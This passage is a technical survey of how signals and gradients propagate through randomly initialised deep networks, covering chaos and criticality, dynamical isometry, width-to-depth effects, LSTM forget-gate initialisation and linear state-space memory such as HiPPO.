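Random networks in the chaotic phase compute very complicated functions. Poole and colleagues fed a circle of inputs into random tanh networks with 1,000 units per layer and tracked the resulting curve through the layers. Its length grows by a factor of √χ per layer. Length alone does not show complexity, since a linear network can also enlarge a circle. But enlarging a circle reduces its curvature in proportion, so the total amount by which its direction turns stays the same. A chaotic tanh network adds bends as it stretches the curve. The curvature settles at a fixed value while the length keeps growing, so the total turning grows exponentially with depth.

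Poole and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer cannot match this for any choice of weights, because on the same scale the length of its curve can grow only with the square root of the width. They also fitted a linear function of the last layer's outputs to a random function of the position on the circle, and the fit improved with depth. With a single hidden layer, increasing the width to 10,000 units did not reduce the error on the function's fast variations.

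The stretching that produces this complexity also makes gradients explode, as it does with the lengthening curves of Raghu and colleagues. With χ = 1.5, the length of a curve passing forward through 50 layers and the size of a gradient passing back through them both grow about 25,000-fold. A network can therefore be extremely expressive at initialisation because it is in the phase where gradients are unstable.

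Complexity also grows at the boundary, where χ = 1. Poole and colleagues' formula adds a constant to the squared curvature at every layer there, so a curve bends more sharply with depth even though its length stays the same. *Critical initialization destabilizes higher input derivatives in wide scalar-input networks* (2026) shows that the condition χ = 1 stabilises first derivatives but destabilises higher ones.

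### The mean is not a typical value

χ describes an average, and the linear networks with Xavier weights, which have χ = 1, showed that a typical draw can fall far below it. The size of the gap follows from the random factor X by which each layer multiplies the squared length of a vector. X has mean 1 and variance 2/n, but the typical squared length depends on the mean of log X. For X near 1,

log X ≈ (X − 1) − (X − 1)²/2

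which has mean −1/n. For example, a layer that halves the squared length and one that increases it by half average out to a factor of 1, but in succession they leave only 0.75. Hanin and Nica prove that after L layers the logarithm of the squared length is close to a normal variable with mean −L/n and variance 2L/n.

With 1,000 layers of 100 units, the logarithm of the squared length has mean −10 and variance 20. The typical squared length is e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005, although the mean is 1. Only about 1.3% of random networks preserve or increase the length. Half of the mean comes from about four networks in a million, which multiply the squared length by more than 22,000. A researcher who averaged over a thousand random networks would probably see none of these and get an average well below 1.

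ReLU makes the drift faster. Hanin and Nica show that with He initialisation and n units per layer, the logarithm of the squared length falls by 2.5/n per layer on average, and its variance grows by 5/n. After 100 layers of 100 units, the typical squared length is about 0.08, compared with 0.37 in the linear network.

Larger weights can correct the typical value but not the variation. In the linear example, increasing V from 1 to about 1.01 stops the downward drift, but the mean squared length grows to about 20,000 over 1,000 layers. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026) describes a similar correction for pairs of inputs. At the boundary where nearby inputs neither merge nor separate, the weight variance is larger in a finite network than mean-field theory predicts.

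When layers have different widths, the ratio L/n becomes a sum of reciprocals. Hanin considers a ReLU network with hidden layers of widths n₁, n₂ and so on, and defines

β = 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …

The mean square of a Jacobian entry does not depend on depth, but Hanin proves that the mean fourth power grows exponentially with β. This instability takes two forms. Gradients vary widely from one random draw to another, so no learning rate chosen in advance suits most draws. They also vary widely between the entries of a single Jacobian, so even a learning rate chosen for a particular draw will be too large for some weights and too small for others. Hanin proves that as a network gets deeper, neither form occurs if β stays bounded, and both occur if it does not.

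A few narrow layers can account for most of β. Ten hidden layers of 100 units have β = 0.1. If the same 1,000 units form five layers of 190 and five of 10, β is 0.53. For a fixed number of units and layers, equal widths give the smallest β. Hanin also reports that, in a training experiment on MNIST with 100 runs for each architecture, β was a good predictor of how many passes through the data a network needed to reach 20% accuracy.

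This dependence on depth relative to width extends beyond ReLU. *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* (Hanin, 2022) finds that L/n acts as the effective depth of a network for a broad class of nonlinearities. For a simplified version of the problem, the paper proves that gradients vanish or explode if and only if L/n is large.

### Preserving every direction

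A gradient can keep its length and still lose most of its information. The singular values of a Jacobian are the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular directions. The condition χ = 1 fixes only the mean of their squares. Dynamical isometry is the stronger condition that all the singular values are close to 1. As *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) explains, gradients then pass uniformly along every direction.

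Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, introduced the condition to explain a puzzling result from training linear networks of different depths on MNIST. Deeper networks took longer to learn when the starting weights were random and scaled to preserve the average length of a gradient, but learning time did not depend on depth when each starting matrix was a random orthogonal matrix. The difference between the two initialisations was modest at around six layers and increased with depth.

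The singular values explain this. A product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so all its singular values are exactly 1. A Gaussian matrix stretches some directions and shrinks others, and multiplying many of them compounds the differences. For very wide linear networks with L Gaussian layers, Pennington and colleagues calculate that the squared singular values have mean 1 and variance L. At 100 layers, the largest singular value is about 17. A limiting law that Hanin and Nica quote for such products implies that half the singular values are below roughly 10⁻¹⁵.

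A typical vector still keeps its length because a few directions grow enough to make up for all the ones that vanish. The squared singular values have mean 1 and variance L, so roughly n/(L + 1) directions account for most of their total. In a network with 100 layers of 1,000 units, that is about 10 directions out of 1,000. When the depth is close to the width, only about one direction remains, and a vector's length depends on chance in that direction. This also shows why L/n controls the variation between draws.

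A nonlinearity makes isometry harder to achieve. Pennington and colleagues solve the case in which each unit has slope 1 or 0, and p is the fraction of units with slope 1. At χ = 1, the variance of the squared singular values across L layers is L/p for Gaussian weights and about L(1 − p)/p for orthogonal ones. A variance of 0 is perfect isometry. ReLU always has p = 1/2. For hard tanh, which leaves numbers between −1 and 1 unchanged and clips the rest, p can be as close to 1 as desired if the signals are small. The table applies the formulas to 200 layers.

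| Network with 200 layers and χ = 1 | Gaussian weights | Orthogonal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 200 | 0 |
| ReLU | 400 | 200 |
| Hard tanh, 99.5% of units with slope 1 | 201 | 1 |

So a deep ReLU network of this kind cannot reach isometry with either distribution, and a hard tanh network can reach it only if its weights are orthogonal and it starts out almost linear. The chaotic networks above, by contrast, start with complicated functions and unstable gradients. An almost linear start does not limit what the network can express later, because training can move its units into the curved or clipped part of φ.

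Pennington and colleagues tested whether isometry matters when χ is already 1. They trained networks with 200 layers of 400 units on CIFAR-10, averaged the results over 30 random starts, and searched for the best learning rate for each of four optimisers. Tanh networks with orthogonal weights and V = 1.05, the closest to isometry, learned orders of magnitude faster than ReLU networks. The choice between orthogonal and Gaussian weights also made a large difference with V = 1.05, but little difference with V = 2 or with ReLU, as the theory predicts. All of these networks had χ = 1, so a stable mean square was not enough to determine how fast they learned.

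Pennington and colleagues varied q* in orthogonal tanh networks and found that a small but non-zero value gave the fastest learning and the highest test accuracy, better than starting with perfect isometry. The same value also kept the singular values closest together later in training.

### Measuring the Jacobian on real data

Researchers can check these predictions on a finite network before training it. *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks using Partial Jacobians* (Doshi, He and Gromov, 2021) defines a partial Jacobian as the matrix of derivatives of the sums zₗ in one layer with respect to the sums zₖ in an earlier one. The paper derives recursions for the partial Jacobian's size and uses them in a numerical test that takes little compute and selects a good initialisation for fully connected, convolutional and normalisation layers.

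The size of the partial Jacobian can be measured without building the whole matrix. One way is to draw the weights, pass in a real input, place a vector of random signs at layer l and backpropagate it to layer k. The squared length of the result, averaged over many choices of signs, equals the sum of the squared entries of the partial Jacobian. Moving k back by one layer changes this sum by a factor that estimates χ. The measurement has to cover many random draws of the weights, and averaging the logarithms gives the typical value instead of a mean that a few extreme draws dominate. This method gives only the sum of the squared singular values. Testing for isometry requires the individual singular values, which usually means computing the full matrix.

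For a single input to a fully connected network, the theory assumes very little about the data. The mean-field recursion depends only on the input's length, and for tanh even the length stops mattering after a few layers. For ReLU networks, Hanin and Nica prove that the on/off pattern of the units affects the Jacobian's singular values exactly as independent coin flips would, whatever the input. A photograph and random noise therefore give the same distribution of singular values at initialisation. In convolutional networks and transformers, the calculation also depends on correlations between positions within an input.

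A training set contains many inputs, however, and a network needs to respond to them differently. Hanin lists the joint behaviour of gradients over a whole dataset as an open question for that analysis. Even at χ = 1, different inputs can become barely distinguishable in the last layers. In a very wide ReLU network with He weights and no biases, the recursion for correlations gives two initially unrelated inputs a correlation of about 0.996 after 100 layers, even though the mean square gradient for each input neither vanishes nor explodes.

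Labatie (2019), in *Characterizing Well-Behaved vs. Pathological Deep Neural Networks*, analyses the whole dataset at once in networks of finite width, and assumes only that the inputs are not all zero. Labatie treats the data and the weights as separate sources of randomness and follows the signal and a small amount of added noise through the layers. Sufficiently deep networks without residual connections either squeeze all inputs towards a single point or line, so that later layers can hardly distinguish them, or amplify the noise exponentially until it overwhelms the signal.

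## Recurrent networks: what they can remember and what they can be trained to remember

A recurrent network applies the same update at every step, and with enough units that update can approximate almost any rule that turns one state into the next. Recurrent networks can therefore approximate any well-behaved dynamical system over a limited time. In *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016) credit this result to a 1993 report by Kenji Doya.

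In the early 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that recurrent networks can carry out any computation a Turing machine can (they are Turing complete) if their units hold numbers of unbounded precision. The proof stores a stack of bits in the digits of one number q. To add a bit b, the network replaces q with q/4 + (2b + 1)/4. To remove it, the network multiplies q by 4 and subtracts 2b + 1. Each bit takes up two binary digits, so a stack of 100 bits needs 200, but an ordinary 32-bit floating-point number has only 24 binary digits of precision, enough for 12 bits.

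In this construction, each added bit multiplies the derivative of q with respect to its earlier value by 1/4. After 100 additions the derivative is about 10⁻⁶⁰, although the network can still recover every earlier bit exactly. Hochreiter, who had studied the problem in a 1991 thesis, wrote that recurrent networks can in principle store past inputs, but learning to do so over many steps takes too long because the error signal vanishes as it propagates backward.

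### Why holding a bit makes the gradient vanish

Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, required a network with memory to store information for any length of time, resist irrelevant inputs, and be trainable in reasonable time. They showed that the first two requirements conflict with the third.

Their simplest example is a single unit with state aₜ, input uₜ and a connection to itself of weight w:

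aₜ = w tanh(aₜ₋₁) + uₜ

If w is below 1, the state decays to zero and the unit loses the stored information. If w is above 1, the state has two stable values, one positive and one negative, so the unit can store a bit as the sign of the state. A strong input at the start sets the sign. Later inputs cannot change it if they all stay below a threshold, which rises with w.

The derivative of aₜ with respect to aₜ₋₁ is w(1 − tanh²(aₜ₋₁)), which is less than 1 at both resting points. A resting point can hold the state only if the update brings nearby states closer together, which requires a derivative below 1. The gradient shrinks by the same factor. The figures below are calculated from the equation.

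| Weight w | Size of input that can never flip the bit | Gradient factor per step at rest | Gradient factor over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | up to 0.007 | 0.91 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1.25 | up to 0.08 | 0.62 | 10⁻²¹ |
| 2 | up to 0.53 | 0.17 | 10⁻⁷⁸ |

A larger weight protects the bit better and makes the gradient vanish faster.

Bengio and colleagues extend the argument to a state with any number of units, aₜ = M(aₜ₋₁) + uₜ. Such a network stores a bit by keeping its state near one of several attractors, which are sets of states that nearby states move towards. Where M stretches small differences, uncertainty about the state grows exponentially, and a slight disturbance can push the state towards the wrong attractor. If instead the Jacobian of M has norm at most λ, with λ below 1, M reduces a distance d from the undisturbed course to at most λd, so a new disturbance of up to (1 − λ)d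 cannot take the state beyond d. But the same λ limits the gradient, which after t steps is at most λᵗ times its original size. With λ = 0.9, the memory withstands disturbances of up to a tenth of d, but after 100 steps the gradient is at most 0.00003 times its original size.

When a network holds a bit robustly in this way, the gradient vanishes at the solution itself, unlike in a linear network, where gradients pass perfectly at the identity solution. A proof that a network can hold a bit like this is therefore evidence that gradients vanish at the weights the proof describes.

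Bengio and colleagues illustrate the effect on training with two modules. Module A detects an event at the start of a sequence, and module B stores it until the end. Before B has learned to store anything, A's output hardly affects the final error, so A receives almost no gradient. Once B stores information reliably, the gradient vanishes as it passes back through B, so A still receives almost none.

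In their experiments, a single unit had to learn to store one bit despite noise. Training rarely succeeded if the starting weight was small or the noise strong, and it became extremely difficult as the sequences grew longer. They also compared six training methods on three tasks, using networks of at most five units. Gradient descent and two variants that used second derivatives did worse as the time span grew. Simulated annealing, a random search that needs no gradient, took about ten times as long as the other methods but performed well on all three tasks, which shows that suitable weights existed and gradient descent was failing to find them.

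The theorem does not cover every kind of memory. *Identifying nonlinear dynamical systems* (2019) uses line attractors, an idea from neuroscience. A line attractor is a continuous line of resting points. Nearby states move towards the line, but states on it neither converge nor diverge, so a gradient along the line keeps its size. But nothing corrects noise along the line, so a hundred independent disturbances of 0.01 typically add up to a drift of about 0.1.

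Bengio and colleagues also stress that their result does not mean that training is impossible. For example, starting with short sequences can help when the task has a short version. Pascanu and colleagues proposed a simpler remedy for exploding gradients, gradient clipping, which scales the gradient down whenever its norm exceeds a limit. Scaling up a vanishing gradient would not work in the same way, because it would enlarge contributions from recent steps as much as those from distant ones.

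### Similar capacity, different trainability

Gated networks multiply parts of their state by numbers between 0 and 1, called gates, which they calculate at each step. The two best-known kinds are long short-term memory (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU). By 2016 gated networks usually outperformed plain recurrent networks, and Collins and colleagues asked whether this was because they could compute more or because they were easier to train.

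They compared six designs: the plain network, the LSTM, the GRU, a plain network with one added gate (UGRNN), a design with gates between layers as well as between time steps (+RNN), and the identity-initialised network (IRNN). For each combination of task, design, depth and size, an automatic tuner chose settings such as the learning rate and the scale of the starting weights. It then trained a network to completion and used the result to choose the next settings. Each combination usually took several hundred to several thousand training runs.

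To measure capacity, Collins and colleagues gave the networks random binary inputs with random labels, which a network can only memorise. If a network gets a fraction p of b examples right, the amount of information it has stored, in bits, is

b · [1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

For 1,000 examples, a perfect score counts as 1,000 bits, 90% correct counts as 531 bits, and 50% correct counts as zero because guessing would do as well. The tuner also chose b to find the most each network could store.

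All the designs stored between 3 and 6 bits per parameter, with an average of about 5, over several orders of magnitude in network size. Plain networks stored slightly more than gated ones. The IRNN stored only about 3.5 bits per parameter, but two other designs fell to a similar level when restricted to ReLU, so the cause was probably the nonlinearity rather than the identity initialisation. In a second test, the networks had to reproduce a random list of 64 numbers some steps after seeing it. Every design could do this almost perfectly, but only with at least 64 units. The designs also performed almost equally well at predicting the next character of Wikipedia text when they had the same number of parameters.

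The architectures differed on two harder tasks, counting parentheses in several parallel streams and adding whole numbers written as strings of characters. Plain networks and IRNNs did worst and needed the most tuning. With one layer, they eventually learned both tasks reasonably well, but on the addition task their best error was still falling after about 2,400 complete training runs. As the number of layers grew, only gated networks could solve the tasks.

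Few researchers could tune their networks as thoroughly as Collins and colleagues did, so the team also trained each design on the parentheses task with 1,000 random choices of settings. The table shows the share of these runs in which the training loss diverged.

| Design | One layer | Eight layers |
|---|---|---|
| IRNN | 56.7% | 44.6% |
| Plain network | 21.5% | 18.7% |
| UGRNN | 20.2% | 11.5% |
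| GRU | 15.5% | 3.2% |
| LSTM | 12.0% | 4.0% |
| +RNN | not applicable | 8.8% |

The capacity figures come from the best of more than a thousand trained networks at each size, so they are lower bounds on what suitable weights could store. Collins and colleagues say they cannot claim to have trained any of the models perfectly. The memorisation test also covered only about five time steps, too few for vanishing gradients to matter much. But if the best run comes close to what a design can express, and results under random settings show how easily it trains, the designs differed little in expressive capacity and greatly in trainability.

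The IRNN shows both the benefit and the risk of starting with an exact memory. It is a plain ReLU network whose recurrent weight matrix starts as the identity and whose biases start at zero. Without new input, every unit keeps its value, and the gradient passes through every active unit with a factor of exactly 1. *Architectural Complexity Measures of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2016) quotes accuracies of 97% for an IRNN and about 35% for a plain tanh network on MNIST digits presented one pixel at a time. But nothing keeps the factor at 1 during training. If it rises to 1.05, a signal grows by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁶ over the 784 pixels of an image, and ReLU does not limit that growth. This may be why more than half of the one-layer IRNNs diverged in the test with random settings.

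### The recurrent skip coefficient

Adding connections that skip over time steps gives a signal fewer updates to pass through. Zhang and colleagues measure this with the recurrent skip coefficient, s. If d(n) is the smallest number of connections that a signal must pass through to travel n time steps, then

s = lim n/d(n) as n → ∞

A plain recurrent network has s = 1. If it also has connections from each step t to step t + 21, then s = 21, and a signal can cross 784 pixels in about 38 connections.

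Zhang and colleagues tested whether a larger s helps in practice. In the adding problem, a network reads a long list of numbers and must output the sum of two marked ones. A standard LSTM with 128 units learned this for lists of up to 400 numbers but failed at 750. An LSTM with s = 30 and about as many parameters learned it for lists of 1,000. On MNIST digits read pixel by pixel, the accuracy of a tanh network rose from 34.9% with s = 1 to 74.9% with s = 9 and 87.8% with s = 21.

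In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the coefficient s without changing the length of the skips. They added connections across k time steps to a two-layer network in three ways. In one arrangement, a signal can use a skip only once, however far it travels, so s stays at 1. The other two have s = k/2 and s = k. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary images and on images whose pixels are shuffled in a fixed order.

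| Network | s | Ordinary images, k = 21 | Shuffled images, k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skips | 1 | 39.5% | 55.5% |
| Skips that leave s unchanged | 1 | 39.9% | 71.1% |
| Skips that partly combine | k/2 | 69.6% | 78.6% |
| Skips that fully combine | k | 71.8% | 86.9% |

Skips that left s unchanged barely helped on ordinary images but raised accuracy by 16 percentage points on shuffled images, so the coefficient explains only part of the improvement.

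The coefficient depends only on the network's diagram, not on its weights. If each connection multiplies the gradient by 0.9, 784 steps without skips leave about 10⁻³⁶ of it, while a shorter path of 38 connections leaves about 0.02. With a factor of 0.5, even the shorter path leaves only about 4 × 10⁻¹², because skips reduce the number of multiplications by a factor of about 21 but do not change the factor at each connection. Similarly, a standard LSTM has s = 1 whatever its gate values, although those values can determine whether its memory lasts for two steps or a thousand. The coefficient also ignores how many paths there are and whether their contributions cancel.

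### The forget gate and its starting bias

An LSTM keeps its memory in a cell c. At each step, it updates the cell and produces an output h:

cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜ tanh(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b)

hₜ = oₜ tanh(cₜ)

The forget gate f, the input gate i and the output gate o are sigmoids of weighted sums of the current input and the previous output, each with its own bias. If f is 1 and i is 0, the cell carries its value forward unchanged, and the derivative of the new value with respect to the old one is 1. The input gate also blocks random inputs that would disturb the value. The LSTM can avoid the conflict that Bengio and colleagues found because it can resist noise without a contracting update. A sigmoid never reaches exactly 0 or 1, but large positive or negative biases bring it as close as desired.

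These gate values are possible, but training does not usually start with them. If the biases start at zero and the weighted sums are small, every gate starts near 0.5. The direct path from one cell value to the next then multiplies a memory and its gradient by 0.5 at every step, so about 10⁻³⁰ of each remains after 100 steps.

Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, showed how to choose the forget gate's bias based on how long the network must remember. A constant gate value f keeps information for about 1/(1 − f) steps, so a memory of T steps needs f = 1 − 1/T. The sigmoid gives that value when the bias is log(T − 1).

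| Starting bias of the forget gate | Gate value | Length of memory in steps | Left after 100 steps | Left after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻³⁰¹ |
| 1 | 0.73 | 3.7 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻¹³⁶ |
| 2 | 0.88 | 8.4 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵⁵ |
| 4.6 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.37 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 6.9 | 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

Earlier researchers had recommended starting the forget gate's bias at 1 or 2, which Tallec and Ollivier consider reasonable for medium-range memory but too small for long-range memory. Their chrono initialisation gives units different time scales, up to Tₘₐₓ, the longest the task is likely to need. For each unit, it draws a number uniformly between 1 and Tₘₐₓ − 1, sets the forget gate's bias to the logarithm of that number, and sets the input gate's bias to the negative of that logarithm.

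Giving the input gate the opposite bias to the forget gate keeps the cell's contents at a moderate size. With a constant new input of 1, a cell settles at i/(1 − f), where i and f are the values of the input and forget gates. If f is 0.99 and i is 0.5, the cell settles at 50, where tanh is nearly flat and passes back almost no gradient. If i is 0.01 instead, the cell settles at 1.

Tallec and Ollivier compared chrono initialisation with a forget bias of 1 in LSTMs with 128 units. In the copy task, a network must reproduce ten characters after a delay. With delays of 500 and 2,000 steps, the standard LSTMs levelled off at the best score possible without memory, while the LSTMs with chrono initialisation did much better. The chrono-initialised LSTMs also learned the adding problem with 750 numbers seven times faster.

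The difference was much smaller on other data. On shuffled MNIST, chrono initialisation reached 96.3% and a bias of 1 reached 95.4%. On Wikipedia text the two scored 1.37 and 1.38 bits per character, and Tallec and Ollivier suspect that short-range patterns matter most there. The network with a bias of 1 learned shuffled MNIST well even though, at initialisation, the direct path across the whole image preserves only about 10⁻¹⁰⁷ of a memory. The pixels near the end still carry information about the digit, and the network can use the gradients they provide to learn to remember for longer.

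A gate that starts close to 1 gives the network a long initial memory but is slow to change. The slope of the gate value f with respect to its bias is f(1 − f), which is 0.25 at f = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at f = 0.999.

*The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018) describes chrono initialisation as a way to create skip-like connections between memory cells. A starting bias can therefore have some of the same effect as a shorter path without changing the recurrent skip coefficient.

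### Mean-field theory for recurrent and gated networks

The table for the forget gate covers only the direct path from cell to cell. Mean-field theory also accounts for the random recurrent weights. Its usual form assumes new weights in every layer, but a recurrent network uses the same ones at every step. In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of RNNs*, Chen, Pennington and Schoenholz (2018) calculated as if the weights were new at each step and compared the results with simulations of ordinary recurrent networks. The approximation changed the numbers but not the overall pattern.

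For a plain tanh recurrent network, the theory resembles that of a deep feedforward network, except that new inputs arrive at every step. If two input sequences keep differing, the states they produce never become identical, and there is no longer a critical point at which a signal could travel forever. Chen and colleagues conclude that noise from later inputs limits how long a plain network can remember.

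They also studied a network with a single kind of gate, the minimalRNN:

hₜ = uₜhₜ₋₁ + (1 − uₜ)x̃ₜ

Here x̃ₜ is a transformed input, and the gate uₜ depends on the input and the previous state. A plain network reaches dynamical isometry only with orthogonal weights on the boundary between order and chaos, which is a line in the space of settings. The minimalRNN reaches it over a region with several dimensions, and orthogonal weights make little difference to it.

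This follows from the derivative of the update, which has one part that contains the gate values and another that contains the recurrent weights multiplied by the gate's slope, u(1 − u). When the gates start near 1, the first part is close to the identity and the slope is close to zero, so the details of the random weights hardly matter.

Gilboa, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of LSTMs and GRUs*, extended the calculation to the two standard gated designs. They found that a large forget bias and small recurrent weights bring the singular values of the step-to-step Jacobian close to 1. As in feedforward networks, controlling only the mean square of the singular values is not enough.

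Gilboa and colleagues tested the predicted time scale ξ on sequences that begin with an MNIST digit and continue with random noise. To name the digit at the end, the network must carry information from the first step. In networks with new weights at every step, curves at three and six times ξ tracked the boundary between successful and failed training well. Ordinary recurrent networks deviated somewhat from the prediction.

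They then trained peephole LSTMs, whose gates depend directly on the cell's contents, on long sequences of pixels. They compared standard initial weights with critical weights, which were chosen to approximately satisfy the isometry conditions. Both worked equally well on short sequences. On longer ones, networks initialised with critical weights trained orders of magnitude faster, and on the longest they were the only ones that trained at all. The theory therefore made a useful prediction about trained networks, even though it describes them only at initialisation and assumes that the weights change at every time step.

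On CIFAR-10 photographs, which the network read in 1,024 steps, a critical start reached 61.8% accuracy, compared with 58.8% for a standard LSTM. The best result came from a time scale much shorter than the sequence. Gilboa and colleagues suggest that part of the sequence may contain enough information to classify the image.

### Nonlinear recurrent networks in 2026

Much recent work on long memory uses linear recurrences or combines recurrence with attention, but researchers are still refining the theory of nonlinear gated networks. *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026), a thesis on changing the time scale of an LSTM after training, describes chrono initialisation in the same terms as Tallec and Ollivier. It also cites later analyses in which the forget gate is still the main influence on how long an LSTM retains information.

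In *A Random-Matrix Criterion for Initializing Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, Fioratti, Marcaccioli and Casola (2026) derive a formula for the scale of recurrent weights at which an LSTM or GRU passes from order to chaos. They draw each weight with standard deviation g/√N, where N is the number of units, and assume that there is no input and no bias in the computation of new memory content. A state of zero then stays at zero, and they examine whether a small disturbance to it dies out or grows.

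With all gate biases at zero, every gate is 0.5, and a small disturbance to an LSTM's cells changes at each step by the matrix

J = ½I + (g/4)U

where I is the identity and U is a random matrix whose eigenvalues fill a disc of radius 1. The eigenvalues of J therefore fill a disc centred on 0.5 with radius g/4. At g = 2 the disc reaches 1, and disturbances stop dying out. Simulations of both LSTMs and GRUs put the transition at the same value.

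At g = 1, the scale that the Xavier rule gives, the edge of the disc is at 0.75. In a wide network, a typical disturbance shrinks to about 10⁻¹³ of its original size after 100 steps. That is far more than the 10⁻³⁰ on the direct path, because the recurrent weights add many other paths, but it is still too small to be useful.

Fioratti and colleagues show that chrono initialisation does not move the critical point, which stays at g = 2 for every choice of time scales if the output gate's bias is zero. Below that point, the time scales still strongly affect memory. If every unit has T = 100 and g = 1, the disc is centred on 0.99 and has a radius of only 0.005, so a typical disturbance keeps about 40% of its size after 100 steps. Two LSTMs equally far from the critical weight scale can therefore differ by more than twelve orders of magnitude in how much of a disturbance remains.

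To test the formula on a task, Fioratti and colleagues used LSTMs to predict a chaotic time series. They kept the recurrent weights at their random initial values and trained only a linear readout. Error on new data was lowest at a weight scale slightly above the predicted critical one. They attribute this shift to the input, which tends to suppress chaos. Training error kept falling as the weight scale increased further into the chaotic range, where the readout could memorise the examples but not generalise. These experiments test how well a random network represents its past inputs, not whether gradients can train its recurrent weights, which Fioratti and colleagues leave to future work.

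## Linear recurrent and state-space models: placing memory in the starting weights

A recurrence with no nonlinearity makes the link between starting weights and memory easy to calculate. In the simplest case the state is a single number:

hₜ = λhₜ₋₁ + bxₜ

An input x adds bx to the state when it arrives, and T steps later λᵀbx remains. The derivative of the state with respect to that input is therefore bλᵀ, whatever the data. After 1,000 steps, about 0.00004 of the input's contribution remains at λ = 0.99 and 0.37 at λ = 0.999, as on the direct path through an LSTM with a constant forget gate. A designer can give such a network a memory of a thousand steps simply by starting λ close enough to 1.

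Bengio and colleagues' tanh unit could hold a bit perfectly while its gradient vanished. In a linear unit, the memory and the gradient shrink by the same factor, so a unit that still retains an input also passes a gradient back to it.

A layer normally has many states, updated by hₜ = Ahₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ, with a matrix A in place of λ. A change of coordinates turns almost any such layer into separate one-number recurrences, each with an eigenvalue of A as its λ. These eigenvalues are in general complex. The magnitude |λ| determines how fast a state decays, and the angle θ determines how fast it oscillates. Deep state-space models stack these layers and put the nonlinearity between them, in small feedforward networks that process each position separately.

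### Storing a sequence and reading it back

*Universality of Linear Recurrences Followed by Non-linear Projections* (Orvieto, De and colleagues, 2023) proves that one diagonal linear recurrence followed by one feedforward network can approximate any sufficiently regular map from input sequences to output sequences of a given length L. The proof first shows that the state can hold the entire input. If the input is one number per time step, the final state of a recurrence with N eigenvalues gives N linear equations in the L inputs, with powers of the eigenvalues as coefficients. If N is at least L and the eigenvalues all differ, these equations determine the inputs exactly. A feedforward network with a width of order L/ε² then computes the desired output from the state with error ε.

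Randomly drawn eigenvalues are distinct with probability 1, so a random recurrence already stores its entire input, at least in exact arithmetic. But if every eigenvalue has magnitude 0.9, only about 10⁻³⁶ of an MNIST digit's first pixel is left by the end of the sequence, and the readout has to magnify it along with any rounding error. At magnitude 0.99, about 0.0004 is left.

Orvieto and colleagues saw this effect when they reconstructed digits from the final state of a random recurrence. They recovered the whole image when the eigenvalue magnitudes were all at least 0.99, but only the most recent pixels when the magnitudes could be anywhere from 0 upwards. The worst-case magnification of errors grows exponentially with N if the eigenvalues are real, whereas complex eigenvalues spaced evenly around the unit circle do not magnify errors. The existence result's bound on the width of the feedforward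 network contains the squared norm of the reconstruction map, so the bound also depends on where the eigenvalues are.

### The curse of memory

Li, E and colleagues (2020) present both a universality theorem and an analysis of training in *On the Curse of Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their targets are weighted sums of past inputs, with weight ρ(s) on the input from s time units ago. They prove that linear recurrent networks can approximate any such target that meets mild conditions. The network weights past inputs by a sum of decaying exponentials, Σₖ aₖ exp(−wₖs), in which exp(−wₖ) corresponds to λ.

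Long memory may require a very wide network. If ρ(s) falls off like 1/s^(1 + ω), Li and colleagues estimate that on the order of ω · (1/ε)^(1/ω) units are enough for an error of ε. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is 10 units at ω = 1 and a billion at ω = 0.1. The estimate is only an upper bound, and the paper leaves open whether so many units are necessary.

Suppose the target has a short-term part, which the network already fits, and a second part at a long delay D, which it has not learned. The derivative of the loss with respect to wₖ multiplies the remaining error at delay s by s · exp(−wₖs). For D = 200 and wₖ = 0.1, this factor is about 4 × 10⁻⁷, so the gradient is nearly zero even though the loss is large. Li and colleagues prove that, once D is long enough, leaving this plateau takes time at least of order exp(cD)/D² for some constant c. They saw similar plateaus when they trained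 a tanh network on a simulated chaotic system with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

The same calculation suggests starting wₖ at 0.005 instead of 0.1, which makes the factor at a delay of 200 about 74. For a fixed starting point that fits the short-term part, the theorem applies to sufficiently long delays, so it does not rule out a start whose slowest units match the task's delay.

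### HiPPO: a memory that weights the whole past equally

Gu, Dao and colleagues (2020), in *HiPPO*, derived a recurrence from a definition of good memory. At every step the state should contain the coefficients of the polynomial that best fits the entire input so far, with equal weight on every moment. For the simplest polynomial, a constant, the best fit is the running average:

cₖ₊₁ = (1 − 1/k)cₖ + fₖ/k

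Here fₖ is the input at step k. The multiplier 1 − 1/k acts as a λ that moves towards 1 as the sequence gets longer. Input j enters with weight 1/j, and the product of the later multipliers, j/(j+1), (j+1)/(j+2), ..., (k−1)/k, is j/k. The input's final weight is therefore 1/k, however old it is. Gu and colleagues prove that, for polynomials of any degree, the gradient of the state at time t with respect to any earlier input also has a size of order 1/t. After 1,000 steps that is roughly 0.001 for both the first input and the last.

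A recurrent network with this memory reached 98.3% accuracy on shuffled MNIST, compared with a published 95.1% for an LSTM. In another test, Gu and colleagues used 256 numbers to summarise a smooth random signal of a million steps and reconstructed it accurately, while an LSTM failed on signals of 1,000 steps.

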